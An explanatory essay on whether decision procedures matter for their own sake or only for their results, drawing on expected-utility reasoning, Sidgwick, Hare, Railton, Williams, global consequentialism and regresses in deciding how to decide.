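# Whether to care about how one decides, or only about what results

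## What it means to care about a way of deciding

A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to get from beliefs and aims to a choice. Examples include a checklist in an emergency ward, a coin toss, a habit of sleeping on large purchases, and a full calculation of costs and benefits. Decision theorists use "outcome" to mean everything the agent cares about in how the world turns out, such as who lives, who is in pain, and what the choice cost. Procedures produce choices, which help produce outcomes, so anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to care about procedures too.

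Philosophers disagree about why we have reason to care about a good way of deciding. It might matter only for its results, as a saw does to a carpenter. It might also be worth having for its own sake, or an act might be rational because it comes from a good way of deciding.

### Ends and means

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, while instrumental value is the value it has only because of what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually have to answer that something just is good. That thing has final value, and the goodness of the earlier things in the chain derives from it.

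Much of the older literature uses the term "intrinsic value", and *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives "terminal value" as a synonym. "Final value" is the safer term, for a reason Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give in *A Distinction in Value*. Strictly, intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties, but people seem to value some things for their own sake because of how those things are related to something else. One of the paper's examples is a dress that people prize just because it belonged to Princess Diana. The paper also considers the objection that the dress is only a means to some indirect connection with her. Whether or not that objection succeeds, people could value procedures in the same way. A doctor might prize a rule for its own sake because her old teacher devised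 it, and then nothing inside the rule would account for the value she sees in it.

### Putting a number on a procedure

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives a simple formal model of means and ends. His idealised decision-maker has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that assigns each outcome a number, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome for each action. In his example, a woman has pneumonia and her sibling can give her penicillin or not. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability given the action.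 Giving penicillin has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and doing nothing has 0.3, so the decision-maker gives the penicillin.

The same sum works for a procedure. Write D for the procedure, o for an outcome, P(o | D) for the probability of that outcome given that the agent uses D, and u(o) for the outcome's utility. Then

V(D) = Σ P(o | D) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

A procedure usually applies to many situations, and P(o | D) averages over them, weighting each by its probability. It also includes effects that don't depend on which act the procedure selects. If D requires an hour of reflection and the patient has ten minutes, the delay is an effect of D and lowers V(D).

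In this formula, u applies only to outcomes, and D appears only as the condition on a probability. The procedure's value may therefore be very large, but it comes entirely from the outcomes. V(D) changes if the agent comes to care about different things, or if the facts about what D leads to change, even though the steps of the procedure stay the same.

Yudkowsky stresses that utility and expected utility are different types of quantity, in the programmer's sense of "type". Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity, as wind speeds and temperatures are. He illustrates the confusion with a philosopher who claims that everyone is selfish, and that a mother helps her son only for the happiness she gets from believing he is well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers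 that she still valued that choice above the others, because of the importance she felt it had. Yudkowsky's retort is "TYPE ERROR". The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes the mother values and ended with a claim about how highly she ranked an action. We can't infer from that ranking whether she was aiming at her own happiness or at her son's survival.

Someone who reasons "this procedure has a high V, so its use is one more good thing about the world" makes the same mistake. V(D) is already a probability-weighted sum of utilities, so including it in u treats an expected utility as a utility.

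Instrumental value disappears from Yudkowsky's simple scheme, because actions there lead straight to outcomes. It returns once the scheme represents intermediate events. If some state B tends to lead to C however one reaches B, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming at B. On his account, instrumental value is only this shortcut in computation, which the planner should drop whenever B would not lead to C. For example, someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket wants to get into the car, but not by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

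### Counting the same good twice

The borrowed value of a good procedure should not be added to the value of its outcomes, because the sum can count the same good more than once. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on an online explanatory site, describes reality as a web of events linked by cause and effect. One can usually assess final value at a single event, whereas an event's instrumental value depends on what follows from it. The sum of all the instrumental values in the web is meaningless, since it may include the same good several times. In the penicillin case, buying the drug, carrying it home and injecting it each have instrumental value because they help save the sister's life. Adding those three values to the value of the life itself gives something like four lives, when only one is at stake.

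The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a long chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on down to Z, which is good for its own sake. The values of A to Y derive entirely from the value of Z. If somebody found a shorter route to Z, the world would be no worse, provided that none of the skipped steps was good for its own sake. By the same reasoning, a hospital that found a way to save the same patients without its treatment rule would lose nothing by giving up the rule.

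Value derived from something else can still be great. Pruss (2021), in *Derivative value*, describes a gold statue by a sculptor with hardly any skill. The statue is worth its weight in gold, yet the sculptor has added almost nothing to the world, and melting the statue down would do no harm. Its value derives from its parts, not its effects, and Pruss treats the distinction between derivative and original value as separate from the one between instrumental and non-instrumental value. As with instrumental value, though, derivative value should not be added to the value of its source, so although the statue is as valuable as the gold, it would be a mistake to count both.

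Treating a way of deciding as good in itself is a mistake that can lead to deaths, though it doesn't always change what someone chooses. Suppose a doctor has two rules for choosing treatments. Rule A saves 90 patients in 100 and rule B saves 80. If utility is the number of patients saved, V(A) = 90 and V(B) = 80, so the doctor uses A. Over time she comes to think of A as a good thing in itself, and she privately adds a bonus of 8 for having used it. A now scores 98 to B's 80. She still chooses A, so nobody could tell from her conduct that she had added the bonus.

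Suppose a doctor cares about deciding by rule A, and counts using it as a bonus worth 8 lives per hundred patients. Rule A saves 90 in every hundred. Researchers then improve rule B so that it saves 95. With the bonus, A scores 98, so the doctor keeps using A, and 5 patients in every hundred die who would have lived under B. She will not switch until B saves more than 98.

| | Lives saved per 100 | Score with a bonus of 8 for using A |
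|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90 | 98 |
| Rule B, at first | 80 | 80 |
| Rule B, improved | 95 | 95 |

The problem comes from adding the bonus to only one side. If the doctor had counted the lives twice for both rules, she would have compared 180 with 190 and correctly picked the improved B. Counting lives twice for both rules can still lead to the wrong choice when some other good is at stake. Suppose the improved B has side effects as bad as the loss of 7 lives. Counted correctly, B scores 88 against A's 90, so she should stay with A. If she counts the lives twice but the side effects once, B scores 183 against A's 180, and she picks B.

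Whether the doctor has made a mistake depends on where the 8 came from. If it is left over from A's old record of saving people, she is making the same mistake as someone who drives to a supermarket that has run out of chocolate. But she might say that she has counted nothing twice, because she cares about patients and, separately, about practising medicine in a certain way, for which she would give up as many as 8 lives in a hundred. Then "A was used" is part of the outcome as she sees it, u may legitimately give it weight, and there is no error in her arithmetic. Most people will think her values monstrous, but that is an objection to what she cares about, which is different from showing that she has double counted.

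Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002) questions whether instrumental value is so plainly secondary. In *Instrumental value*, he argues, against the general view among philosophers of value, that if it is a kind of value at all, it is a kind of final value, which a thing has because of its relations to other things. Even if he is right and usefulness is something to value for its own sake, the doctor would still have to say how much it is worth compared with a life before adding her bonus. She could not use V(A) as the answer, because V(A) is the number of lives, which she has already counted.

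### Three questions that are easy to run together

V(D) measures what a procedure is worth as a cause, which is partly an empirical question. The answer depends on facts such as how many patients rule A saves, how long it takes to apply, and how other people behave once they know that the doctor follows it. A lot of apparent disagreement about ways of deciding is disagreement about such facts.

Whether a procedure matters for its own sake is a different question, which data about survival rates can't settle. The formula doesn't settle it either, because it leaves u open, and an agent's utility function can depend on how she reached her decision as well as on what resulted. Some philosophers defend valuing procedures this way, though the procedures they defend are more appealing than the doctor's.

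A further question is whether an act is rational because a worthwhile procedure produced it. Rule A loses 10 patients in 100. Suppose the doctor can see that her patient will be one of them, because he is allergic to the drug that A prescribes and A has no step for allergies. V(A) is still 90, and she knows of no better rule. Is it rational to give him the drug? The natural reply is that there is a better rule after all, which is A with an exception for allergies. That seems right for this patient. It helps less where the benefit depends on the agent's not being someone who makes exceptions, as with promises and threats, or in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already rewarded the people it expects to pass up a sure gain. In these cases the procedure may be the best one to have, even though the act it prescribes looks like a plain loss when the time comes.

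Almost any combination of answers is possible. Our doctor could hold that A is worth 90 lives, that it has no value beyond those lives, and that she should still depart from it today. Someone else could value a procedure for its own sake and deny that this makes what it produces rational.

### Questions that generate further questions

The doctor needs some way to compare rule A with rule B, such as a clinical trial. But a trial is also a procedure, and she can ask whether it is a good one. To answer that, she needs a method for judging trials, and the same question then applies to that method. Philosophers call this an infinite regress, a series that has a first step but never ends because each step leads to another.

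A regress is not automatically a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* uses the natural numbers as its example of an endless series that hardly anyone finds worrying. Every natural number is followed by another, but a person can count six eggs without going through them all.

The entry illustrates the troubling kind of regress with a bag of sugar. Anne has none, so she borrows a bag from Breanna. Breanna had none either and borrowed hers from Craig, who borrowed his from Devi, and so on forever. If the chain stopped somewhere, the last lender would be a bag short, and we would know where Anne's sugar came from. In the endless chain, Anne gains a bag without anyone losing one. Each person's sugar has to be explained by the next lender's, and nobody had any to start with. A regress is vicious when, as here, no question in the series is answered until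 the next one is.

Borrowed value would be in the same position if everything were good only for the sake of something else. Aristotle thought that in that case "all desire would be futile and vain", and concluded that people must desire something for its own sake. In V(D), the utilities of outcomes supply the value that isn't borrowed. The doctor's rule is good because of its results for the patients, and those results are valued for their own sake.

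An endless chain can still explain something, according to the metaphysician Ricki Bliss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bliss's view that whether a regress is vicious depends on what one wanted explained. If we ask why Anne has sugar, the answer is that she got it from Breanna, and there is a similar answer for every person down the line. But the chain doesn't explain why there is any sugar in it at all. Bob Hale draws a similar distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations. In a transmissive explanation, one thing has a feature because another thing had it first and passed it on, as with the sugar. In a non-transmissive explanation, the second thing may also have the feature, but its having it isn't part of the explanation.

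The doctor's regress could be of either sort. If her trial can support rule A only after she has shown that trials are a good method, and she can show that only after vindicating the method by which she judges trials, and so on, she will never get as far as treating anyone. But perhaps the trial can support A without all this. Peter Klein, who defends endless chains of reasons in the theory of knowledge, suggests that one claim may be a reason for another simply because it makes the other sufficiently probable. On that view the trial results favour A because they make it likely that A saves more patients, whether or not anyone has examined the method behind the trial. Anyone who wants to can still ask what supports that method, and can go on asking such questions without end. A sceptic will grant that the results favour A but say that the doctor is not yet entitled to rely on them.

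## What makes an act right and how to decide, from 1874

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone it affects. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874, now usually read in the seventh edition of 1907), Henry Sidgwick wrote that the most obvious way to follow the theory is to estimate, before each choice, how much pleasure and pain each option would bring. He did not think that a utilitarian always has to decide that way.

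The reason is easiest to see in a person who wants only his own happiness. People get much of their pleasure from satisfying desires for other things, such as a friend's welfare or success at a game. Someone too absorbed in his own happiness lets those desires weaken and loses the pleasure of satisfying them. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of egoistic hedonism. He concluded that a rational egoist should put his goal partly out of sight and aim at something else, but not that the pursuit of pleasure is futile.

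Sidgwick also thought the paradox fairly easy to live with. People often grow so attached to a means that they forget its end, and some even sacrifice the end to it. If forgetting the end altogether is that common, forgetting it as much as egoism requires should not be hard. The egoist also doesn't have to produce new desires by an effort of will, because people tend to become interested in whatever they work at. Sidgwick admitted that the egoist has to go without the exquisite pleasure some people find in complete self-renunciation, since he cannot both wish to secure his happiness and be willing to lose it. But Sidgwick considered that pleasure too rare to be an important objection.

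A criterion of rightness is whatever makes an act right, whether or not anyone consults it when deciding. Sidgwick pointed out that even if the criterion is everyone's happiness, people need not consciously aim at it. If experience shows that people produce more happiness by often acting from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, finds similar claims in earlier utilitarians. Bentham wrote in 1789 that motives are good or bad only because of their effects. Mill went further in 1843, arguing that each person should treat nobility of character as an end that takes precedence over happiness when the two conflict, because nothing would do more to make human life happy than an abundance of noble characters. Mill is recommending something like the bonus the doctor gave to rule A, but he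 defends it by its results. An agent might therefore have a purely instrumental reason to value a way of acting for its own sake.

### A standard and a method

Critics long objected that nobody could apply act utilitarianism, which judges each act separately, or that trying to apply it led to paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Similarly, it may be true that the best treatment for a patient is the one that will do him the most good, even though this gives the doctor no method for finding that treatment. Her difficulty in finding it is no evidence that the claim is false.

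Bales's distinction protects the criterion but leaves open how people should decide. R. M. Hare offered an answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which separates two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, that upbringing and experience have made second nature. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose these principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no partiality, who could think critically all the time, and a "prole" with extreme human weaknesses, who could only follow intuitions. Real people resemble each to some degree, so they have to judge when to trust their own critical thinking.

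Hare's position belongs to what Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls indirect utilitarianism, along with that of Peter Railton, discussed below. The argument for it applies to consequentialism in general, the family of theories that judge acts by how good their outcomes are, whether or not happiness is the only good. It has four steps:

1. An act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome.
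2. People who calculate outcomes before every choice bring about worse outcomes than they would by using some other procedure.
3. Adopting a procedure, or training oneself in it, is itself an act, so the criterion in step 1 applies to it.
4. People who can adopt the better procedure therefore ought to do so.

The conclusion depends on step 1, so it can hardly be a reason to reject step 1. In the notation V(D), the argument is that constant calculation has a lower V than some alternative, even though calculating means trying to find the act with the best results.

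Step 2 is an empirical claim, and Greaves (2016), in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, gives three reasons to believe it. The first is that calculation takes time, so a bystander who works out every consequence of rescuing a drowning child will be too late. The second is bias. Suppose you have promised to telephone a tiresome elderly aunt at eight and are then invited to a party. If you decide by estimating the harm to her and your enjoyment of the party, you have an incentive to underestimate the harm and overestimate the enjoyment. The third is that constant calculation can distance people from their own affections, damaging their relationships and leaving them lonely. Similar problems arise in law, where courts and citizens could make little use of a statute requiring everyone to do whatever would have the best overall consequences.

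All this still supports calculating consequences when there is time, the information is good and the person deciding has no stake in the answer, as when a hospital committee chooses which vaccine to buy. Which decisions meet those conditions is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how much time and effort deliberation takes.

### Juan and Linda

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) develops the point about affection with the example of two husbands. When a friend praises John's devotion to his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help where they are especially well placed to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone, and that his affection makes helping her no great burden. Anne might reasonably feel hurt by this, because John seems to look at their marriage from outside and find it a good use of his efforts.

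When Juan is asked the same thing about his wife, he says, "I love Linda. I even like her." The friend presses him about the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who needed help most. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out, but he doesn't think family always comes first.

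Juan can defend his marriage on impartial grounds, but he usually acts for Linda's sake and not in order to do what is right. Railton adds a counterfactual condition, which is that Juan would seek to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. This condition restricts which motives he keeps, but it is not one of his everyday motives.

Railton calls a person who lives like this a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person is committed to leading whichever life open to him has the best outcomes, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Railton contrasts this with subjective consequentialism, the view that one should try to work out the best act at every choice. Objective consequentialism is only a criterion of rightness, and someone can accept it while rejecting the subjective view.

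Railton argues that people can change their motives to get better results. He gives the example of a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. A coach tells him to care more about the game itself, and he gradually learns to. His play improves, and if it had not, he would have given up the attempt. He need not hide from himself that he still wants to win, and his new love of the game is genuine even though he acquired it to win. Railton also argues that caring about something for its own sake does not require putting it above everything else. If it did, nobody could care that way about both a spouse and a child, because only one could come first in a conflict.

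### A wrong act from the best character

Railton denies that an act is right just because the best decision procedure led to it. One of his examples is a disposition to help immediately in emergencies. Suppose that someone with this disposition saves a life in 90 emergencies out of 100, and in the other 10 does something useless that a minute's thought would have prevented. Someone who always stops to think saves a life in those 10 but acts too late in 40 of the other 90, for a total of 60 lives saved. The first disposition is better, even though it leads to the wrong act 10 times. Which disposition is better also depends on what is at stake in each emergency. If each of the 10 mistakes led to four deaths, the person who helps immediately would save only 50 lives on balance, and it would be better to stop and think.

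She doesn't know at the time that she is making a mistake, but Railton extends the argument to people who do know. Juan and his wife Linda work in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week Linda sounds depressed, and Juan thinks of making an extra trip. He knows that the fare would pay for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would do more good than the trip, even allowing for Linda's low spirits, his own guilt and any harm to the marriage. He could stay at home and donate the money if he tried, but given his character he will not try, and he goes to see Linda.

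Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly, though it may still be true that he ought to have the character that leads him to do so. If Juan were the kind of person who would have written the cheque, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and he might have become more cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life. An act can therefore be wrong even if it comes from a character the person ought to have. In the same year, Derek Parfit described a parallel in the theory of rationality, which he called "rational irrationality".

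When Railton calls the trip wrong, he means only that something better was available. Whether anyone should blame Juan is a separate question. Railton suggests that readers who feel that the trip is right may be reacting to the sort of man who could stay at home and write a cheque while his wife was miserable. He also allows for a rare exception. If departing from a good disposition even once would destroy it, that loss is one of the results of the departure, which may then not be right after all.

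Other theories do judge an act by whether it fits the best rules or the best kind of conscience. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it complies with the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Railton objects that following those rules could be disastrous where other people don't accept them. In 1976, Robert Adams proposed that we have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of us. Railton rejects this too, because even that conscience may sometimes demand an act with worse results than another the agent could have performed.

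The doctor with the allergic patient is in a similar position. On Railton's view, giving the drug is wrong even if rule A is the best rule she could have. If she can't learn to make exceptions for allergies without becoming worse at treating everyone else, she should keep A, even though it will sometimes lead her to do the wrong thing. But this gives her very little help at the bedside, because she knows which act is right and the theory implies that she should have a disposition that will stop her from choosing it.

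### Williams's objections

Bernard Williams thought utilitarianism had a serious problem if it implied that people should not use it. One of his worries was that, if most people do best by following ordinary moral rules and a few can do better by calculating, utilitarianism seems to favour a society in which an informed elite manages everyone else's beliefs. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors.

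The worry rests on the idea that people must be able to teach a true moral theory openly without violating it. Railton replies that this requirement begs the question, because it exempts teaching a theory from being judged by its results. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists in that world would have reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory, but the punishments would not show that consequentialism was false. Railton also denies that openness prevents abuse, since a different demon could make manipulation more common whenever people followed Kant.

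The demon example shows that a theory can be true even when believing it would be harmful, but it doesn't make rule by an elite any more attractive. Consequentialists can reply, more practically, that an elite would have the same biases as everyone else and more power to act on them. If those biases are a reason for ordinary people to follow rules, they are a reason for officials to do so too. Hare's theory does not need a separate class of calculators, because the same person thinks critically in quiet moments and intuitively the rest of the time. Williams doubted that people could live with this division, since they would have to see the world through their loyalties and also regard those loyalties as useful devices.

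Williams's best-known objection is about a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives two replies. Railton's is that utilitarians can adopt or tolerate non-utilitarian motives. The other is that concern for particular people can be part of utilitarian motivation, so a good utilitarian cares directly about individual people rather than an abstract total.

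The first reply gets rid of the extra thought, but Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem goes beyond the agent's motives, because the conditions under which someone would end a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. Two people may have dinner together every week and enjoy it equally. If one of them would stop coming as soon as he could do more good elsewhere, it is doubtful that he is a friend, even if he never thinks of this.

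Railton's own reply is that all commitments have conditions, and that the critic must show that these ones would destroy the relationship. Juan's conditions come from his moral character, which may be part of what Linda loves in him. This is plausible if the condition is that Juan would change his life if he found it morally indefensible. It is much less plausible if he would leave whenever another arrangement promised slightly more good, and the criterion of rightness by itself does not distinguish the two cases. Railton must also claim that people who are ready to leave for small gains do less good in the long run. Pettit (2023) instead revises the account of what is valuable, arguing that consequentialism stops conflicting with ordinary human psychology once it takes the right goods into account.

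### Judging everything by its results

Railton applies the test of results to characters as well as acts, and global consequentialists apply it to everything. Ord traces the view to Parfit, who applied the test to the climate and the colour of our eyes, and to Shelly Kagan, who added sewer systems and suns. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a general formula in 2000, by which the right thing of any kind is the best thing of that kind. The right act is the one with the best results, and the right motives are the ones it would be best for the person to have. Acts, rules and motives are each judged separately, so the rightness of one doesn't depend on the rightness of another.

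The formula must also specify how a thing is used, because its results depend on that. The best set of laws to enact may not be the best set to campaign for. Ord calls these different uses roles, and gives the example that the best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best ones for her to instil in Rochester or to renounce. Greaves includes the role in the definition, so that the right thing of any kind, in a given role, is the one that would have better consequences in that role than any alternative.

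This can produce verdicts that seem to conflict. The right act may differ from the one the right procedure would select, and both may differ from the one the right laws require, which leaves it unclear what the agent should do. Greaves raised this problem in 2016 but set it aside, and Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency. We can say without contradiction that Juan has the right character and performs the wrong act, since these judgements are about different things. But if Juan has the right character, he will not perform the right act, so he will fall short by one judgement or the other.

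How serious this is depends partly on what the word "right" applies to. Pettit and Smith apply it to everything, so their theory has several requirements, and Juan won't meet them all. Ord points out that Parfit and Kagan say only that some motives or rules are "best", and keep "ought" and "right" for acts. Parfit and Kagan's version ranks characters and procedures, but its only requirements are about what to do. On that version, Juan ought not to take the trip, even though his character ranks highly.

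It may then be unclear what global consequentialism adds. *Local evaluation* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, says it sounds like a tautology that the best character to have is the one that brings about the best outcome if you have it. The post gives the claim content by contrasting it with the view that we should judge dispositions only by the good they produce through actions. The two views differ when a disposition has other effects, as when a demon harms people just because someone has it. V(D) counts all effects, so it measures procedures in the global way.

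In *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, Thornley asks whether the theory lets us say anything that act consequentialism does not. In his main example, a doctor named Sarah kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Nobody will find out, and the victim has no family or friends. Act consequentialists have to call the act right, so they seem unable to criticize Sarah at all. Global consequentialists can add that her ruthless motives and calculating decision procedure are wrong, because compassion and spontaneity have better results in most situations.

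Thornley replies that act consequentialists can criticise Sarah too. Only an unusually ruthless person would be likely to do what she did. People tend to become ruthless by acting ruthlessly, and ruthless people tend to go on acting that way. Her act is therefore evidence that she has acted wrongly in ordinary situations before and will do so again. Act consequentialists can also say that people ought to develop compassionate motives, since developing a motive is an act. Ord had noticed, however, that motives take time to change. If Sarah began changing hers just before the operation, she would fail to save the five and would still be ruthless for some time afterwards. Thornley's appeal to her other acts is meant to avoid this problem. If her motives didn't affect what she did in ordinary situations, and had no other effects, global consequentialists would have no grounds for criticising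 them either.

If Thornley is right, the two theories give much the same practical advice, and neither gives a procedure any value apart from its results. Thornley also notes a view, which he credits to Chappell and McElwee, that acts are right because of their results but motives are right for some other reason, such as being a fitting response to the situation. Someone who applied this view to procedures could agree with Railton about every act and still think Sarah's way of deciding would be objectionable even if it did no harm.

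### Naive calculation

Critics of utilitarianism often imagine someone who lies or steals whenever a quick estimate favours it. *Beyond Action*, a thesis on global consequentialism, takes up the classical utilitarians' reply that the theory requires people to use the decision procedure with the best outcome, and that naive calculation is not that procedure. Some utilitarians have recently defended a stronger claim, that acting on such an estimate is usually wrong even when judged only by the expected utility of that single act.

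They argue that a rough calculation is only evidence about an act's expected utility, and often poor evidence. Suppose you estimate that breaking a promise would do 10 units of good, but you also know that people who reach this conclusion are right only 1 time in 20 and do 5 units of harm the other 19 times. The expected utility of breaking the promise is then 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25. So you should keep the promise, and you can work this out by considering only this act. The rule that people should keep their promises matters because it summarises evidence about how such acts turn out.

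The argument from unreliability differs from Railton's, although both are reasons to be wary of calculation. Juan knows that the cheque would do more good, so he has no error to correct. The argument from unreliability therefore can't show that his trip is right, and he still needs Railton's defence of his character. It is strongest in cases like the aunt's, where the person calculating has an interest in the result and nobody checks the figures.

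Some critics reply that the argument fails when the stakes are high enough. With the same odds, breaking the promise has positive expected utility once the possible gain exceeds 95 units. Some people who work on preventing human extinction believe that small donations save enormous numbers of future lives in expectation. The critics say that if this is right, a utilitarian should steal to fund the work even if the theft will probably backfire.

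Defenders answer that the critics have raised the possible gain but left the possible loss at 5. A theft that is discovered can discredit the cause, frighten off donors and lead to the loss of the money. If the cause is enormously important, so is that damage. If failure would set the work back by as much as success would advance it, then the size of the stakes doesn't matter. The theft has positive expected utility only if it is more likely than not to succeed, and 1 chance in 20 is far too low. A critic can still describe a theft that is almost certain to succeed and would do little damage if it failed. Utilitarians who accept that description have to accept that the theft would be right, though they can doubt that a real person who believed she was in that position would be correct.

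## Deciding how to decide when thinking is costly, from 1954

Hare and Railton both think that people should calculate on some occasions and rely on principle or habit on others. Telling these occasions apart also takes thought. Part of the case against constant calculation was that thinking takes time and effort, and that counts equally against spending long deciding when to calculate.

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derives expected utility from axioms about preference. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to choose once among complete plans for the rest of her life, each covering everything that might happen. Savage thought this preposterous and remarked that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He recommended applying the theory to small, isolated problems, but he had no general rule for choosing them.

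Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) quotes a sharper example from Savage (1967), in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on all the logical consequences of what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. The theory therefore requires the person to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether doing so would lead to paradox.

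Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, proposed in 1955 that people often set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. He later called this satisficing. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* gives the example of a woman booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room for less than $150, within five miles, in a hotel with at least three stars and breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets every condition. She may pass up an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, but she will probably finish quickly.

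She still has to choose the conditions. If she asks for too little, she may get a bad room, and if she asks for too much, she will be searching all evening. In some problems she can calculate the best aspiration level, but then she would be doing one calculation to avoid another.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality ignores those costs. Good's definition seems to give Savage what he wanted, since a type II rational person won't compute the digit of π when the computation costs more than the prize. But she has to know what the computation would cost and be worth, and she may need to think to find out.

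### Buying a washing machine

Suppose a woman needs a washing machine. The first decent one she sees would be worth 100 to her. An hour spent comparing models would get her one worth 12 more, but the hour is worth 5 to her. She could also plan the comparison first by working out which features matter to her. Planning would get her a machine worth a further 3, but would take time worth 4 to her.

| What she does | Value of the machine | Cost of thinking | Net value |
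|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at once | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Compares, then buys | 112 | 5 | 107 |
| Plans, compares, then buys | 115 | 9 | 106 |

She should compare without planning, and then stop. But she doesn't have this table and would have to estimate the figures herself. Suppose making the estimate lowers her result by 2. She is then better off making it if she would otherwise have bought at once (105 instead of 100), but worse off if she would have compared models anyway (105 instead of 107).

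Let p be the chance that, without the estimate, she would have bought at once rather than compared. Making the estimate then gains her 7p − 2 on average, so it is worthwhile if p is greater than 2/7. But to use this formula she has to know that comparing is worth 7 more than buying at once, which is part of what the estimate was supposed to tell her. She could first make a rough guess at the 7, but she could then ask whether making that guess was worth the trouble.

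The buyer knows what she wants and accepts that she should maximise expected utility. She faces a regress only because thinking takes time and effort, whereas other regresses of this kind begin with doubt about which norm is right or with desires about one's own desires.

### Whether the regress does any harm

Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. Planning can also be intelligent or stupid, so on that view intelligent planning would need intelligent planning before it, and so on without end. Ryle thought this reduced the view to absurdity.

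Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that some regresses are harmless, and proposes a test for regresses that involve decisions. Such a regress is harmless if the recommendation is the same at every level above some point, and vicious if the recommendation keeps changing.

Smith (1991) asks the more basic question in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide*: "Is There a Regress Problem?" Several complaints are easily confused here. One is that the buyer would never act, like a doctor who had to justify every method before using it. But the table only compared the results of thinking for different lengths of time, so it didn't require the buyer to justify every method first.

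Thorstad describes the regress as a series of decision problems. In the basic problem, the buyer's options are washing machines. A fuller version adds ways of choosing a washing machine, and a still fuller one adds ways of choosing among those. Thorstad distinguishes several worries about this series. One is that no version is complete, because each leaves out the ways of deliberating about the options it contains. Another is that a complete version exists but has no rational solution. A third is that the fuller the version, the less it looks like a problem that a person of limited ability could face.

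### A firm that never settles on a rule

Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser published a formal treatment of the regress in 1988, and Mongin later gave a simpler version about a firm deciding how many workers to hire. The best number depends on the wage. If the wage is e and the firm hires d workers, its profit is U(e, d). A rule r assigns a number of workers to each wage, and at the first level the firm looks for the rule that makes U(e, r(e)) as large as possible at every wage.

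Rules cost money, because the firm has to pay programmers to work them out. At the second level the firm counts this cost, C(e, r), and looks at each wage for the rule that maximises

U(e, r(e)) − C(e, r).

Suppose there are two possible wages, and that a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions.

| Rule | Profit at the low wage | Profit at the high wage | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
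| Hire 10 if the wage is low, 6 if it is high | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Always hire 10 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Always hire 6 | 80 | 60 | 1 |

At the first level, the flexible rule is best. At the second, "always hire 10" is better when the wage is low, by 99 to 95, and "always hire 6" is better when it is high, by 59 to 55. The firm should therefore choose its constant rule according to the wage, but that instruction is itself a flexible rule, and the second level omits the cost of working it out. The third level includes that cost and replaces the instruction with something simpler, which the firm again varies with the wage, and so on. In Mongin's model, no level includes its own cost. He proves that if rules with more distinct decisions always cost more, the series never settles unless the best rule at the first level is already constant.

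In my table, the firm hires 10 workers at the low wage and 6 at the high wage at every level, but the rule does not settle.

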